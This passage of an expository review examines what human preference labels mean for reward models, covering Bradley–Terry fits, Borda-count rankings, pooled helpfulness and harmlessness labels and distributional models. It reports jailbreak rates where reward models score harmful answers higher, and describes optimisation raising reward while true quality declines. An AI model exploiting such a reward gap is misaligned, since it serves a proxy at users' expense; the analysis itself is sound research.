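Ghafouri and colleagues consider what they call the strongest version of the standard view, which admits that today's noise models are too simple but holds that better ones are already available. Developers can add terms for particular annotators and items to the Bradley–Terry model, for example

P(A over B) = σ(k × [r(x,A) − r(x,B)] + b).

Here k is the annotator's reliability on a given subject, and b is the effect of something irrelevant, such as which answer appears first. If both are zero, the annotator chooses between the answers at random, and the model learns nothing about the answers from the label.

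The researchers agree that such extensions exist but argue that the distinction between kinds of response is still needed. They would leave out non-attitudes or give them little weight, ask better questions where preferences are constructed, and repair the labelling task where it produces artefacts. They think a single scale of noise would hide these differences. They add that standard noise models are poorly suited to errors that lean in one direction, as they believe inconsistent harm ratings do.

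Their point about direction is the weaker of the two, because it relies on the inconsistency ratio and a term like b can represent a consistent push in one direction anyway. Estimating the extra terms is the more serious difficulty. If an annotator chooses A and B equally often, k may be zero, meaning the annotator is choosing at random, or the two scores may be equal. To tell which, developers need to see how the annotator chooses across many pairs, preferably with some repeats. To estimate b, they need to change only the order or wording. A richer model may well be enough in principle, but it needs data that most preference datasets don't contain.

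Collecting some of that data can be inexpensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. They admit that the repeats would identify unreliable annotators but wouldn't show whether those annotators had no view or a constructed one.

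Measuring the stability of labels cannot establish what an annotator was judging. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend using interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to find out how people interpret the question. Another approach is to compare labels with the considerations that should have influenced them.

### Principles that agree and principles that conflict

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, study the freedom annotators have in applying principles to particular answers, which they call discretion, by analogy with judicial discretion. They started from 21 principles, including "be helpful", "avoid harm", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech". For each pair of answers, they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which answer followed each principle better. GPT-4o could also reply that neither did, or that the principle was irrelevant.

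These judgments put each pair into one of three groups:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer, and no principle favours the other.
- Conflict: at least one principle favours each answer.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer.

The two answers about the mole would probably be a case of conflict, because "be helpful" favours A and "avoid professional advice" favours B. If A instead told the user to ignore the mole, there would probably be a consensus for B.

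Buyl and colleagues applied this method to 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (HH) and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF (PKU). The principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of pairs. In one of these, a user asked how to convince a friend of atheism. The annotator chose a reply that asked the user to consider how belief might be good for the friend. "Balance both sides" and "avoid harm" favoured that reply, while "be helpful" and "be obedient" favoured the other reply, which asked how the user wanted to persuade the friend.

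The views about labels differ most clearly when principles conflict. When every relevant principle favours the same answer, an annotator who weighs everything and one who judges a single relevant aspect will choose the same answer, unless they make a mistake. If Buyl and colleagues' figures are roughly right, how much the annotator considers makes no difference to the correct label in many pairs. It matters in the 15% to 20% of pairs where the annotator has to sacrifice one principle for another, and a longer or more detailed list of principles would probably reveal more of these pairs.

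### Labels that go against a consensus

An all-things-considered ranking shouldn't put an answer first when every relevant consideration favours the other one. Buyl and colleagues measure how often labels do so:

arbitrariness = share of consensus pairs in which the label goes against the consensus.

Buyl and colleagues leave out pairs on which the annotator has no preference. The table gives the results for human labels and for three kinds of reward model. The researchers trained the first two kinds themselves on each dataset. The third is the most downloaded reward model for each dataset, which was also trained on other data.

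| Source of the choice | HH | PKU |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, general preference | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Reward model based on Llama-3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% |
| Reward model based on Mistral-7B | 22.9% | 13.1% |
| Most downloaded reward model | 21.0% | 18.3% |

Buyl and colleagues conclude that annotators often use their discretion arbitrarily. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) draws on the philosophy of interpretation and describes labels that go against a consensus as cases of misreading or ignoring the principles. He argues that where principles conflict or are indifferent, the label can't be derived from them, so someone has to use judgment. That judgment may come from the annotator, or it may enter through the instructions, the tie-breaking rule or the way developers combine labels, and its source can't be identified from the finished labels.

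That account of conflict seems right, but nobody had asked the annotators to apply these 21 principles, so they can't have misread or ignored them. Buyl and colleagues took the list from the starting statements of *Collective Constitutional AI*, a project that drew up rules for a chatbot with public input, because neither dataset came with a full list of its own. An annotator who chose the clearer or politer answer may have had a good reason that wasn't on the list.

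A consensus also doesn't measure how much better one reply is than the other. If two replies are equally harmless and one is very slightly more helpful, there is a consensus for the more helpful one, even though 20 principles may give no reason to prefer either. Random utility theory predicts that people will often choose the less helpful reply because the gap between the scores is so small. A stable overall ranking with ordinary errors could therefore produce a fairly high arbitrariness rate.

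The reward models give some indication of how much of the opposition is error, because a model trained on many labels shouldn't learn to reproduce random slips. On HH, the two models that Buyl and colleagues trained opposed the consensus less often than the human labels did, as we'd expect if training had removed some noise, but they still opposed it in more than a fifth of cases. Some of that may be the models' own mistakes, since they predicted only about 75% of HH labels correctly. The rest would have to be a systematic difference between the annotators' choices and GPT-4o's judgments of what the principles required.

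### Whose judgment of the principles

Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's judgments are a weak point in their method, since it can take discretion to decide whether an answer follows even a single principle, such as "reject cruelty". To guard against a simpler problem, a preference for whichever answer comes first, they asked about each pair in both orders and dropped the few cases where the order changed the result, but the remaining judgments could still be wrong.

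When Buyl and colleagues asked GPT-4o which HH answers it preferred overall, it opposed the consensus less than 1% of the time, compared with 9.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers attribute GPT-4o's low rate to its role as the judge, since it was agreeing with itself. A different judge would have found a somewhat different consensus, and so a different rate of human arbitrariness.

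We can work out roughly how much this could matter. Suppose the consensus points to the wrong answer in a share e of pairs, and people go against the correct consensus in a share d, independently. The observed rate is then

d(1 − e) + e(1 − d).

If GPT-4o gets the consensus wrong in one pair in ten, the observed rate of 28.9% implies that annotators actually go against the consensus about 24% of the time. If it gets one pair in five wrong, the figure is about 15%. Nobody knows GPT-4o's true error rate, but even moderate error makes annotators look considerably more arbitrary than they are.

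The question on the form can also make labels look arbitrary. HH's workers on this task had to pick the more harmful of two replies. Suppose neither reply is harmful, and the two differ only on the principle "be helpful". The worker has no reason to side with the more helpful reply, because the question wasn't about helpfulness. If workers pick at random in such cases, about half of their labels will go against the consensus when scored against the whole list of principles, even though they did the task as asked.

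PKU's separate labels for helpfulness and safety provide a partial check. The helpfulness labels contradicted the consensus in 20.0% of cases and the safety labels in 14.0%, a difference much larger than the statistical uncertainty. Most of the 21 principles concern harm, fairness or rights, so it makes sense that helpfulness labels depart from them more often. Some of what the measure counts as arbitrariness then results from asking a different question. This favours the view that a label reflects only the question annotators were asked, at least for the labels PKU collected one aspect at a time.

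### Which principles win

For pairs where principles conflict, Buyl and colleagues count how often the label sides with each one. If "avoid harm" and "be helpful" favour different answers in 100 pairs and the labels go with "avoid harm" in 70, its supremacy over "be helpful" is 70%. They then look for a weight w for each principle that best reproduces all of these results at once:

P(label sides with principle c over principle d) = σ(w_c − w_d).

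This is the Bradley–Terry model again, applied to principles instead of answers. The researchers compare it to chess ratings, which predict the result of a game from the difference between the two players' ratings.

The highest priorities in the human labels on HH were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom. No principle prevailed every time. Buyl and colleagues point out that a low priority for helpfulness fits the purpose of this part of the dataset, which was to avoid harm. It is also what we'd expect from workers who answered a question about harm and gave little thought to anything else, so we can't conclude from the order of priorities that they weighed helpfulness and found it less important.

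The PKU results are more favourable to the idea of an overall ranking. The general preference labels implied a different order of priorities from either set of single-aspect labels. On a scale from 0% for identical orders to 100% for reversed ones, the general labels were 25.6% away from the helpfulness labels and 32.1% away from the safety labels. This suggests that people who gave a general preference weren't simply reporting one of the two aspects. Buyl and colleagues infer that these people put helpfulness ahead of safety, but the evidence is weak because each distance has a standard error of about four points.

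The reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained were fairly close to the general human labels, with distances of 14.3% and 20.5% on HH and about 16% on PKU. The most downloaded models were further away, at 28.4% and 36.3%. The trained models evidently learned a good part of the annotators' priorities from labels that contained no explicit principles.

However, a principle can get a high weight just because it often favours the same response as another principle that annotators care about. In the pair about the mole, "avoid harm" and "avoid professional advice" may both favour B. Choosing B then counts as a win for both over "be helpful", even if the annotator cared only about harm. Because many of the 21 principles overlap, it's hard to tell which ones influenced people. The model also gives each principle one weight for all situations, whereas an annotator might care about avoiding professional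 advice when the subject is a mole but not when it is a recipe. Averaging over such cases would make a sensible annotator seem to apply the principle inconsistently.

### Features that predict people's choices

Researchers can start with measurable features of the answers rather than with principles, and see which features help predict the labels. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, did this with HH. They trained ten language models to score answers from the text alone, then gave the models four measurements: the answer's length, whether it was a refusal, how toxic its language was, and how closely its meaning matched the prompt's. The new score was the sum of a part based on the text, a part based on the four features, and a part that let a feature's effect depend on the text.

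Oprea and Bâra measured how well the scores separated chosen from rejected answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every model stayed below 0.74 without the extra features. Adding them improved every model, and the best reached 0.84. The features must therefore carry information about people's choices that the models had not extracted from the text.

No single feature had much effect on the scores, but combinations of features did influence them. The mixture of questions in HH could explain this. Suppose refusals win 80% of comparisons when workers are asked which reply is more harmful, and 20% when they are asked which is more helpful. With equal numbers of both questions, refusals win half the time overall, so refusing seems to have no effect. Its large effect shows up only in a model that also takes the conversation into account. As with Bai and colleagues' reward models, single-aspect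 and overall labels could both produce this pattern. The result is evidence against the view that annotators simply reward length or caution everywhere.

A feature such as length can also predict choices without being anyone's reason for choosing. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses features that are closer to the reasons people might give. The researchers showed a language model ten labelled comparisons at a time and asked it for ten features that could explain the choices. After five rounds, they merged these into a short list, which in one run had 12 features. They then used logistic regression to find the feature weights that best predicted the participants' choices.

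The resulting model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, close to the 73.9% that participants repeated after three days. If participants made mistakes independently in each session, 73.9% agreement means that each choice matched their real preference about 85% of the time (0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.74). Someone who knew those preferences would then predict about 85% of the labels, compared with the model's 72.8%, so on this assumption participants had lasting reasons for choosing that the 12 features missed.

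The same study also varied one consideration experimentally, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. The researchers told the assistant to use its memories of the participant conservatively, ordinarily or aggressively. Participants preferred the answer written with memory in 43.3% of comparisons under the conservative instruction, 38.7% under the ordinary one and 34.6% under the aggressive one. The way an assistant uses personal information therefore seems to have affected their overall verdicts, even though they were asked only which answer they would rather receive. But the aggressive instruction may have changed the answers in other ways, such as by making them longer or less focused, and participants could have been reacting to that.

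## What a single score learns from labels that mean different things

A training set can mix labels for which answer is more helpful, labels for which is safer, overall verdicts and arbitrary clicks. The reward model has to fit one score per answer to all of them. Developers might hope that the differences cancel out, leaving a score close to an overall judgment even if few labels express one.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what such a score measures. It uses the term hidden context for anything that influences a label but isn't given to the reward model, which receives only the prompt and the two answers. The annotator's identity and mood are hidden context, and so is the question on the form when developers pool answers to different questions.

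### A score that counts wins

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average rate of winning against the others:

Borda(A) = average of P(A over C) across all other answers C.

The proof assumes unlimited labels, equally many comparisons of every pair of answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Adding a penalty on large scores does not change the order. Real training sets often have only one label per pair, and a neural network has to give similar answers similar scores, so the theorem describes the goal of training rather than what a particular reward model has learned.

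The idea of the proof is simple. The loss is lowest when each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, because if an answer won more often than predicted, raising its score would reduce the loss. Now let every answer also play one game against itself and count half a win for it, in the predictions as well as in the data. With r₁ to rₙ as the scores of all the answers, the predicted wins of an answer with score r are

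W(r) = σ(r − r₁) + σ(r − r₂) + … + σ(r − rₙ).

The same function W applies to every answer and rises with r, so one answer scores higher than another exactly when it has more predicted wins. This is also exactly when it won more often.

This argument doesn't require people to choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the link between scores and wins back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, but notes that the early versions all assumed the model was true. Developers can't avoid the result by dropping the reward model, because *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that an assistant trained with DPO also follows the Borda count.

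The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the 18th century for elections. It can reward voters for misreporting their rankings. A voter who prefers the first of three candidates and fears that the second will win can rank the second last, even if they like the third less. An annotator who understood the training process could do the same, and the label would then reflect a tactic rather than their actual preference.

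A slight preference counts as much as a strong one, and this matters most for what the score means. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly rather not read about a grant for low-income students, while a few users need that information badly. Most labels go against mentioning the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

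### An answer that is good in both respects

The same loss of information can occur when annotators agree about the responses but answer different questions about them. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. One response complies fully, with amounts and conditions. A second complies partially, listing the products that nobody should mix and explaining what to do after an accident. A third refuses. Annotators agree on how helpful and how safe each response is, but 60% of the labels record which response is more helpful and 40% record which is safer.

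| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted total (60/40) | Average rate of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| Partial answer | 9 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Refusal | 0 | 10 | 4 | 40% |

Full compliance ranks first on helpfulness, followed by the partial answer and then the refusal. On safety the order is reversed. Full compliance therefore wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, and the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the three answers scores of about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. The weighted totals put the partial answer well ahead. It is only one point less helpful than full compliance and nine points safer, but the labels record only which answer is better on each criterion, not by how much.

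Changing the mix of questions wouldn't put the partial answer first. If a share h of the labels concerns helpfulness, the partial answer beats the refusal in a share h of comparisons and beats full compliance in a share 1 − h, so it always wins half of its comparisons overall. Full compliance comes first if h is above one half, and the refusal does if h is below. The developer may never have chosen h as a weight, since it depends only on how many labels of each kind they bought.

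Adding one more answer does change the result. Suppose the data also include a mediocre answer that scores 5 on both questions. The partial answer beats it every time, but full compliance beats it only on helpfulness. The partial answer now wins 67% of its comparisons, while full compliance still wins 60%. The partial answer therefore moves ahead, although no one's judgment of either answer has changed.

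Less careful annotators could also produce a better ranking. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that if one person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, many labels for each pair show how far apart that person's scores are, because people make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. Suppose the annotators in the example choose this way on each question, getting a one-point difference right 73% of the time and a nine-point difference right almost always. Full compliance then beats the partial answer in only 44% of labels (0.6 × 0.73), and the partial answer ranks first. If annotators get one-point differences right more than 87.5% of the time, full compliance ranks first again.

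A single score can rank one option first even when most labels favour another option over it. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct an example. Option 1 is worth 10 in 60% of contexts and 0 in the rest, option 2 is worth 3 in 90% and 1 in the rest, and option 3 is always worth 2. Most labels favour option 1 over each of the others, and it also has the highest average value. But option 2 beats option 3 so often that it wins 65% of its comparisons, against 60% for option 1, so the reward model ranks option 2 first.

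### A ranking that nobody gave

Missing rankings cause a different problem. Suppose that in the mole example, A+, the slightly improved version of A, beats A in 90% of labels, while A and A+ each beat B in half. The small-improvement test produces this pattern when annotators who can't rank a pair click at random.

To match the 90% win rate, A+ must score ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than A. To match the even splits, B must have the same score as both A+ and A. No set of scores can do both, because the even splits would make A+ and A equal. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives A+ a score of about 0.58, B a score of 0 and A a score of about −0.58.

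| Comparison | Share of labels | Prediction of the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 90% | 76% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 64% |
| B over A | 50% | 64% |

The reward model ranks A+ above B and B above A, which no annotator did, and it understates the only preference the annotators had. More labels wouldn't help, because these scores are already the best fit to unlimited data.

B's rank also depends on what else is in the data. We can replace A with B−, a slightly worse version of B that loses to B 90% of the time and splits evenly with A+. B then scores 0.58 and A+ scores 0, so the reward model now ranks B first, even though the comparison between A+ and B is still an even split.

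A developer could notice that the predictions miss the labels by 14 percentage points if each pair had many labels, but with only one label per pair there would be no observed percentages to compare with the predictions.

### Helpful and harmless labels in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data. They numbered the options from 0 to 1 and made each option below 0.8 worth its own number. An option numbered a, where a was 0.8 or more, was worth either 2a or nothing, with equal probability. The average value keeps rising past 0.8, but an option's win rate against the others drops there from about 90% to 45%. The scores they fitted closely followed the win rate.

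The researchers then studied Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. The two kinds of conversation were so different that reward models trained on the original labels could infer from the prompt whether workers had judged helpfulness or harm. To hide which standard applied, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. GPT-3.5 agreed with the original workers 63% of the time when it used the same standard as they had.

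The researchers trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B, a small language model from Meta, and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful help. Each pair had a safe answer and a harmful one. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful answer higher. The researchers also measured how often each model agreed with people about which of two answers to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

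| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

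The single score trained on both kinds of label favoured the harmful answer in 47 of the 187 pairs (25.1%). The model trained on harmlessness labels alone did so in 7 (3.7%), but it was useless for judging helpfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that combining two competing standards in one score is one cause of jailbreaks. Their results fit the Borda theorem, but almost any way of averaging the two standards would give a rate between 3.7% and 52.4%, so the artificial data are better evidence for the theorem.

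The relabelling affects how far the result applies, because the original labels only partly hid the context. Pooling should do most damage when the prompt doesn't show which standard applies, as with the question about cleaning products, which either a worried parent or someone planning harm might ask.

### Scores with a spread

The last four rows of the table come from models that Siththaranjan and colleagues call distributional. These give each answer a range of possible scores, to represent how its value varies with the hidden context. The mean-and-variance version gives each answer a bell curve with its own centre μ and width s. It predicts

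P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The categorical version divides the scale into ten levels and gives each answer a probability for each level. Both versions learn from ordinary preference labels, and nobody has to record which question an annotator answered.

The spread of each answer's scores can reveal that a dataset mixes standards. The researchers calculated how much of the total variation in scores comes from differences between answers rather than from the spread within each one. For the mean-and-variance model, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both together. The categorical model showed the same pattern at lower values. A low share doesn't show what kind of hidden context is responsible, since ordinary errors also widen the spread.

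The distributional models were more vulnerable to jailbreaks than the single score when the researchers compared answers by their average score. The improvement came from comparing answers by the score that each would fall below only 1% of the time. A harmful answer that is very helpful has a high average but also a wide spread, so it does badly under this more cautious rule. The categorical model's jailbreak rate fell from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no change in its accuracy on helpfulness.

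A categorical model can fit the cleaning-products example exactly. In this model, full compliance is at a high level 60% of the time and a low level otherwise, the refusal is high 40% of the time and low otherwise, and the partial answer is always in the middle. The model draws each answer's level independently and breaks ties at random, so it predicts all three 60% win rates. The cautious rule then picks the partial answer.

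But another set of ranges fits the same labels equally well. In this set, full compliance is always at level 3. The partial answer is at level 4 in 40% of cases and level 2 in the rest, while the refusal is at level 4 in 40%, level 2 in about 27% and level 1 in about 33%. The win rates are again 60%, but now full compliance has no spread, and the cautious rule picks it. Which version a real model learns depends on the shape of its ranges and on what it carries over from other prompts. The fall in jailbreaks is therefore encouraging evidence about this dataset, but a distributional model can't be relied on to recover information missing from the labels.

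### What binary choices leave undetermined

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value of answers from such comparisons, however many labels it has. Suppose A is always worth 0. In one case, B is worth 3 half the time and −1 the other half, so it is better than A on average. In the other, B is worth 1 half the time and −3 the other half, so it is worse on average. B wins half the comparisons in both cases, so any method that uses only the labels must give the same ranking in both.

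To do better, developers need some measure of how strong each preference is. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using the time people take to choose.

Different mixes of complete rankings can also produce the same pairwise labels. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that when annotators are of different types, pairwise choices can't identify the mix of types, and that developers need rankings of at least three answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise reports that binary labels can blur together the preferences of different groups, and that developers can't separate them without richer feedback. In the cleaning-products example, the 60% win rates came from two opposite rankings, but they could also come from four groups: 40% of annotators rank full compliance first, then the partial answer, then the refusal;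 20% rank the partial answer first, then full compliance, then the refusal; 20% rank the refusal first, then full compliance, then the partial answer; and 20% rank the refusal first, then the partial answer, then full compliance. With rankings of all three answers, a developer could see whether anyone puts the partial answer first. OpenAI had complete rankings for InstructGPT but split them into pairs before training. Even complete rankings wouldn't show that full compliance is only one point more helpful than the partial answer.

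Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, ask what developers can learn when some annotators would have answered "neither" if the form had let them. They assume that a forced choice turns each "neither" into the toss of a fair coin, and define three quantities for a pair of answers:

- μ is the share of free responses that would favour A minus the share that would favour B.
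- α is the share that would be "neither", whether because of a tie, incomparability or a refusal to judge.
- τ is the variance between annotators in how far each of them leans towards A or B.

The chance of a click on A is then (1 + μ)/2. Anonymous forced choices reveal μ but only set limits on the other two. The value of α can be anything up to 1 − |μ|, which is twice the share of labels that went to the less popular answer. If A gets 75% of the labels, up to half of all responses could be coin tosses, compared with at most a tenth if it gets 95%.

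An even split is the least informative result because it barely constrains τ and α. Each row of this table describes a different situation that produces an even split.

| Situation | Two annotators choose differently | One annotator chooses differently the second time | Would answer "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer A, half firmly prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
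| Nobody can rank A and B | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that the two disagreement rates always differ by τ/2, so developers can use repeated labels from the same people to measure how much of the disagreement is lasting. Repeated labels can't distinguish wavering from having no ranking unless the form also lets people answer "neither". Developers therefore need both repeated labels and "neither" answers to measure lasting disagreement, wavering and the lack of a ranking.

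These proofs are sound for the model they assume, but Saravanan and colleagues tested the results only on simulated data. An annotator who tosses a coin once, remembers the result and gives the same answer each time would seem to have a firm preference. Repeats can also be hard to get. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that even a platform with very many comparisons may struggle to obtain several from the same user.

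The extra data also would not show which aspects people had judged, because someone who always judges helpfulness and someone who always judges safety would look like two people with opposite overall rankings.

### Confidence where labels split

A reward model that gives each answer a single score can, in principle, still show that a pair is contested by scoring the two answers nearly equally. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested whether reward models do this. They obtained the individual labels behind MultiPref, in which four annotators compared each pair, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five annotators rated each answer. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different answers, leaving out pairs where every preference was slight or a tie. They found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

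Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on each dataset, once with the majority's choice for each pair and once with every annotator's label. The table gives the average probability that the models assigned to whichever answer they scored higher, on pairs held out from training.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all labels |
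|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Annotators diverged | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |

The models were almost as confident about contested pairs as about agreed ones. Training on all the labels lowered their confidence overall but did little to help them distinguish the two.

Zhang and colleagues found that the size of the score gap identified contested pairs slightly worse than chance, at 0.44 to 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This result doesn't follow from the Borda theorem. If a contested pair had many labels, split evenly, and no other answers were involved, the gap would be zero. The models had to predict from the text alone how people would react to new answers, and it seems they learned which answer usually wins but not when people disagree.

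Distributional models did better at detection. The earlier mean-and-variance method scored 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, but it predicted only 53% and 57% of preferences, compared with 65% to 68% for single-score models trained on the same data. Zhang and colleagues built a version that also learned from ties and from the difference between slight and strong preferences, and allowed for similar answers getting similar ratings. It predicted preferences as well as the single-score models did and raised detection to 0.62 and 0.58. A model that predicted the whole spread of HelpSteer2's ratings reached 0.65. The figures are modest, but they suggest that a spread is easier to learn from labels that record more than which answer won.

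### When the errors stay small

Pooling labels preserves the order of two answers when one wins on every question. If A is both more helpful and safer than B, then on either question A also beats every answer that B beats. A therefore wins more often on average, and under the conditions of the Borda theorem it also gets a higher score. In the pairs that Buyl and colleagues examined, their principles conflicted only about 15% to 20% of the time. If that is typical, a reward model trained on pooled labels should rank most pairs correctly even if no single label expresses an overall verdict.

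Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if hidden context shifts the value of every answer by independent random amounts from the same distribution, the fitted scores rank the answers by their average value. Ordinary slips may well meet this condition, but differences between questions usually don't, because they affect the value of some answers far more than others. In the cleaning-products example, full compliance is worth 10 on one question and 0 on the other, while the partial answer is worth 9 on both.

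*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) compares RLHF with two methods that use pairwise preferences directly instead of reducing them to one score. One treats the choice of answers as a game between two players, and the other repeatedly moves from the current answer towards answers that people tend to prefer to it. All three methods produce the same assistant if the preferences fit a single score exactly, and if they nearly fit, the results differ slightly, roughly in proportion to the misfit.

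This supports using a single score when preferences are close to a consistent ranking, but a good fit doesn't show that the ranking takes everything into account. In the cleaning-products example, the Bradley–Terry model predicts win rates of 57%, 63% and 57%, all close to the true rate of 60%. Yet full compliance still scores higher than an answer that is almost as helpful and much safer.

### How optimisation enlarges them

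A small error in the scores can cause a large error in the assistant's behaviour. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(gap/β), where gap is the difference between their scores and β sets how strongly the developers hold the assistant to its starting behaviour. Suppose the starting model gives each of the three answers about cleaning products equally often.

| Training | Full compliance | Partial answer | Refusal | Average weighted total |
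|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.3 |
| β = 1 | 43% | 33% | 25% | 6.5 |
| β = 0.33 | 61% | 27% | 12% | 6.6 |
| β = 0.1 | 93% | 6% | 0.4% | 6.2 |
| β close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 |

Light training raises the average total because it mostly replaces refusals, which have the lowest total. Heavier training replaces the partial answer with full compliance, and the average falls below its starting value. The score used to train the assistant rises throughout. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes this pattern as a general risk of RLHF, in which the reward keeps rising as the assistant moves away from its starting point, while true quality peaks and then declines. Here the decline happens even though the reward model has unlimited labels and every label correctly answers its question.

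The example suggests that developers should worry more later in training. Early on, an assistant can improve a good deal by dropping answers that are worse in every respect, and pooled labels identify those correctly. After that, the remaining answers are each better in some respect, and their scores depend on how many labels of each kind the developers collected and which answers they happened to compare. A smaller β lets training push the assistant further into these trade-offs. *Distortion of AI Alignment* studies the extreme case, where nothing holds the assistant to its starting behaviour, to test whether training moves the assistant towards higher average value at all.

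The same thing happens to answers that nobody could rank. If the assistant starts by giving A+, B and A equally often, training with β at 0.1 leads it to give A+ 99.7% of the time. The labels justify dropping A, since annotators preferred A+ to it, but they don't justify dropping B, which won as many comparisons with A+ as it lost. Users with a suspicious mole may still be well served by A+, but almost none of them will get the cautious answer.

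## Whether "neither is better" can be recorded and learned

If annotators can't rank A+ and B, a developer might want training not to push the model toward either answer. The developer would need labels that show which pairs annotators couldn't rank. Many labelling forms have no option for recording this, and developers who do collect it often discard it before training.

### What happens to an undecided annotator

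Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did ask. They trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. Contractors could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they were unable to compare them. When someone called the clips equal, the researchers counted half a label for each, so the pair added

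−½ log σ(gap) − ½ log σ(−gap)

to the training loss. This is lowest at a gap of zero, so an "equal" label pulls the two scores together. When someone could not compare the clips, the researchers left the pair out.

Leaving a pair out doesn't stop the reward model from ranking it. Suppose annotators decline to rank the two answers about the mole but usually choose the more detailed answer to other questions. The reward model will learn from those other labels to reward detail, and will score A, the more detailed answer, above B. Counting the pair as equal would cause a different error. If annotators can't rank B against either A or A+, equal labels would pull all three scores together, although A+ is better than A.

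For Llama 2, a language model released in 2023, Meta compromised by requiring annotators to pick an answer and then grade how much better it was. The lowest grade, "negligibly better or unsure", covers annotators who see a tiny difference, find the answers equal, cannot weigh them or don't know enough to judge. Meta still trained on these picks. It required a larger gap between the two answers' scores for stronger grades but no extra gap for the lowest, so it treated an unsure annotator's pick as an ordinary label.

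An "about the same" button at least separates people with a preference from people without one, but developers often drop its responses, as OpenAI did with the ties in InstructGPT's rankings. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped both ties and slight preferences, and kept only about a third of the judgments. Strong preferences may well be the cleanest data on what people care about, but a model trained only on them gets no examples of pairs that people found close.

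Benavoli and colleagues identify another problem with forcing a choice, using a model of a system that learns a person's utilities from choices and then either acts or leaves the decision to the person. A system that assumes a complete ranking wrongly treats choices between incomparable options as errors. If it is also confident about what the person wants, it has less reason to leave decisions to them. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that omitting a "neither is better" option could affect how much control people keep, as well as how answers score.

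### Adding a tie to the Bradley–Terry model

Statisticians worked out how to handle ties in paired comparisons long before anyone trained a reward model. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper (1967) supposed that judges overlook small differences. As in random utility theory, the annotator forms an impression of each answer, but now picks A only if its impression beats B's by more than a threshold, ln θ. This gives

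P(A over B) = σ(gap − ln θ)

P(B over A) = σ(−gap − ln θ),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. When θ is 1 there are no ties and the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. A larger θ makes ties more common.

Roger Davidson (1970) instead made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two preference probabilities:

P(A over B) = e^(gap/2) / D

P(B over A) = e^(−gap/2) / D

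P(tie) = ν / D,

where D is the sum of the three numerators and ν controls how common ties are. The table compares the models for two equally scored answers and for a gap of 2.2.

| Model | Gap 0: A / tie / B | Gap 2.2: A / tie / B |
|---|---|---|
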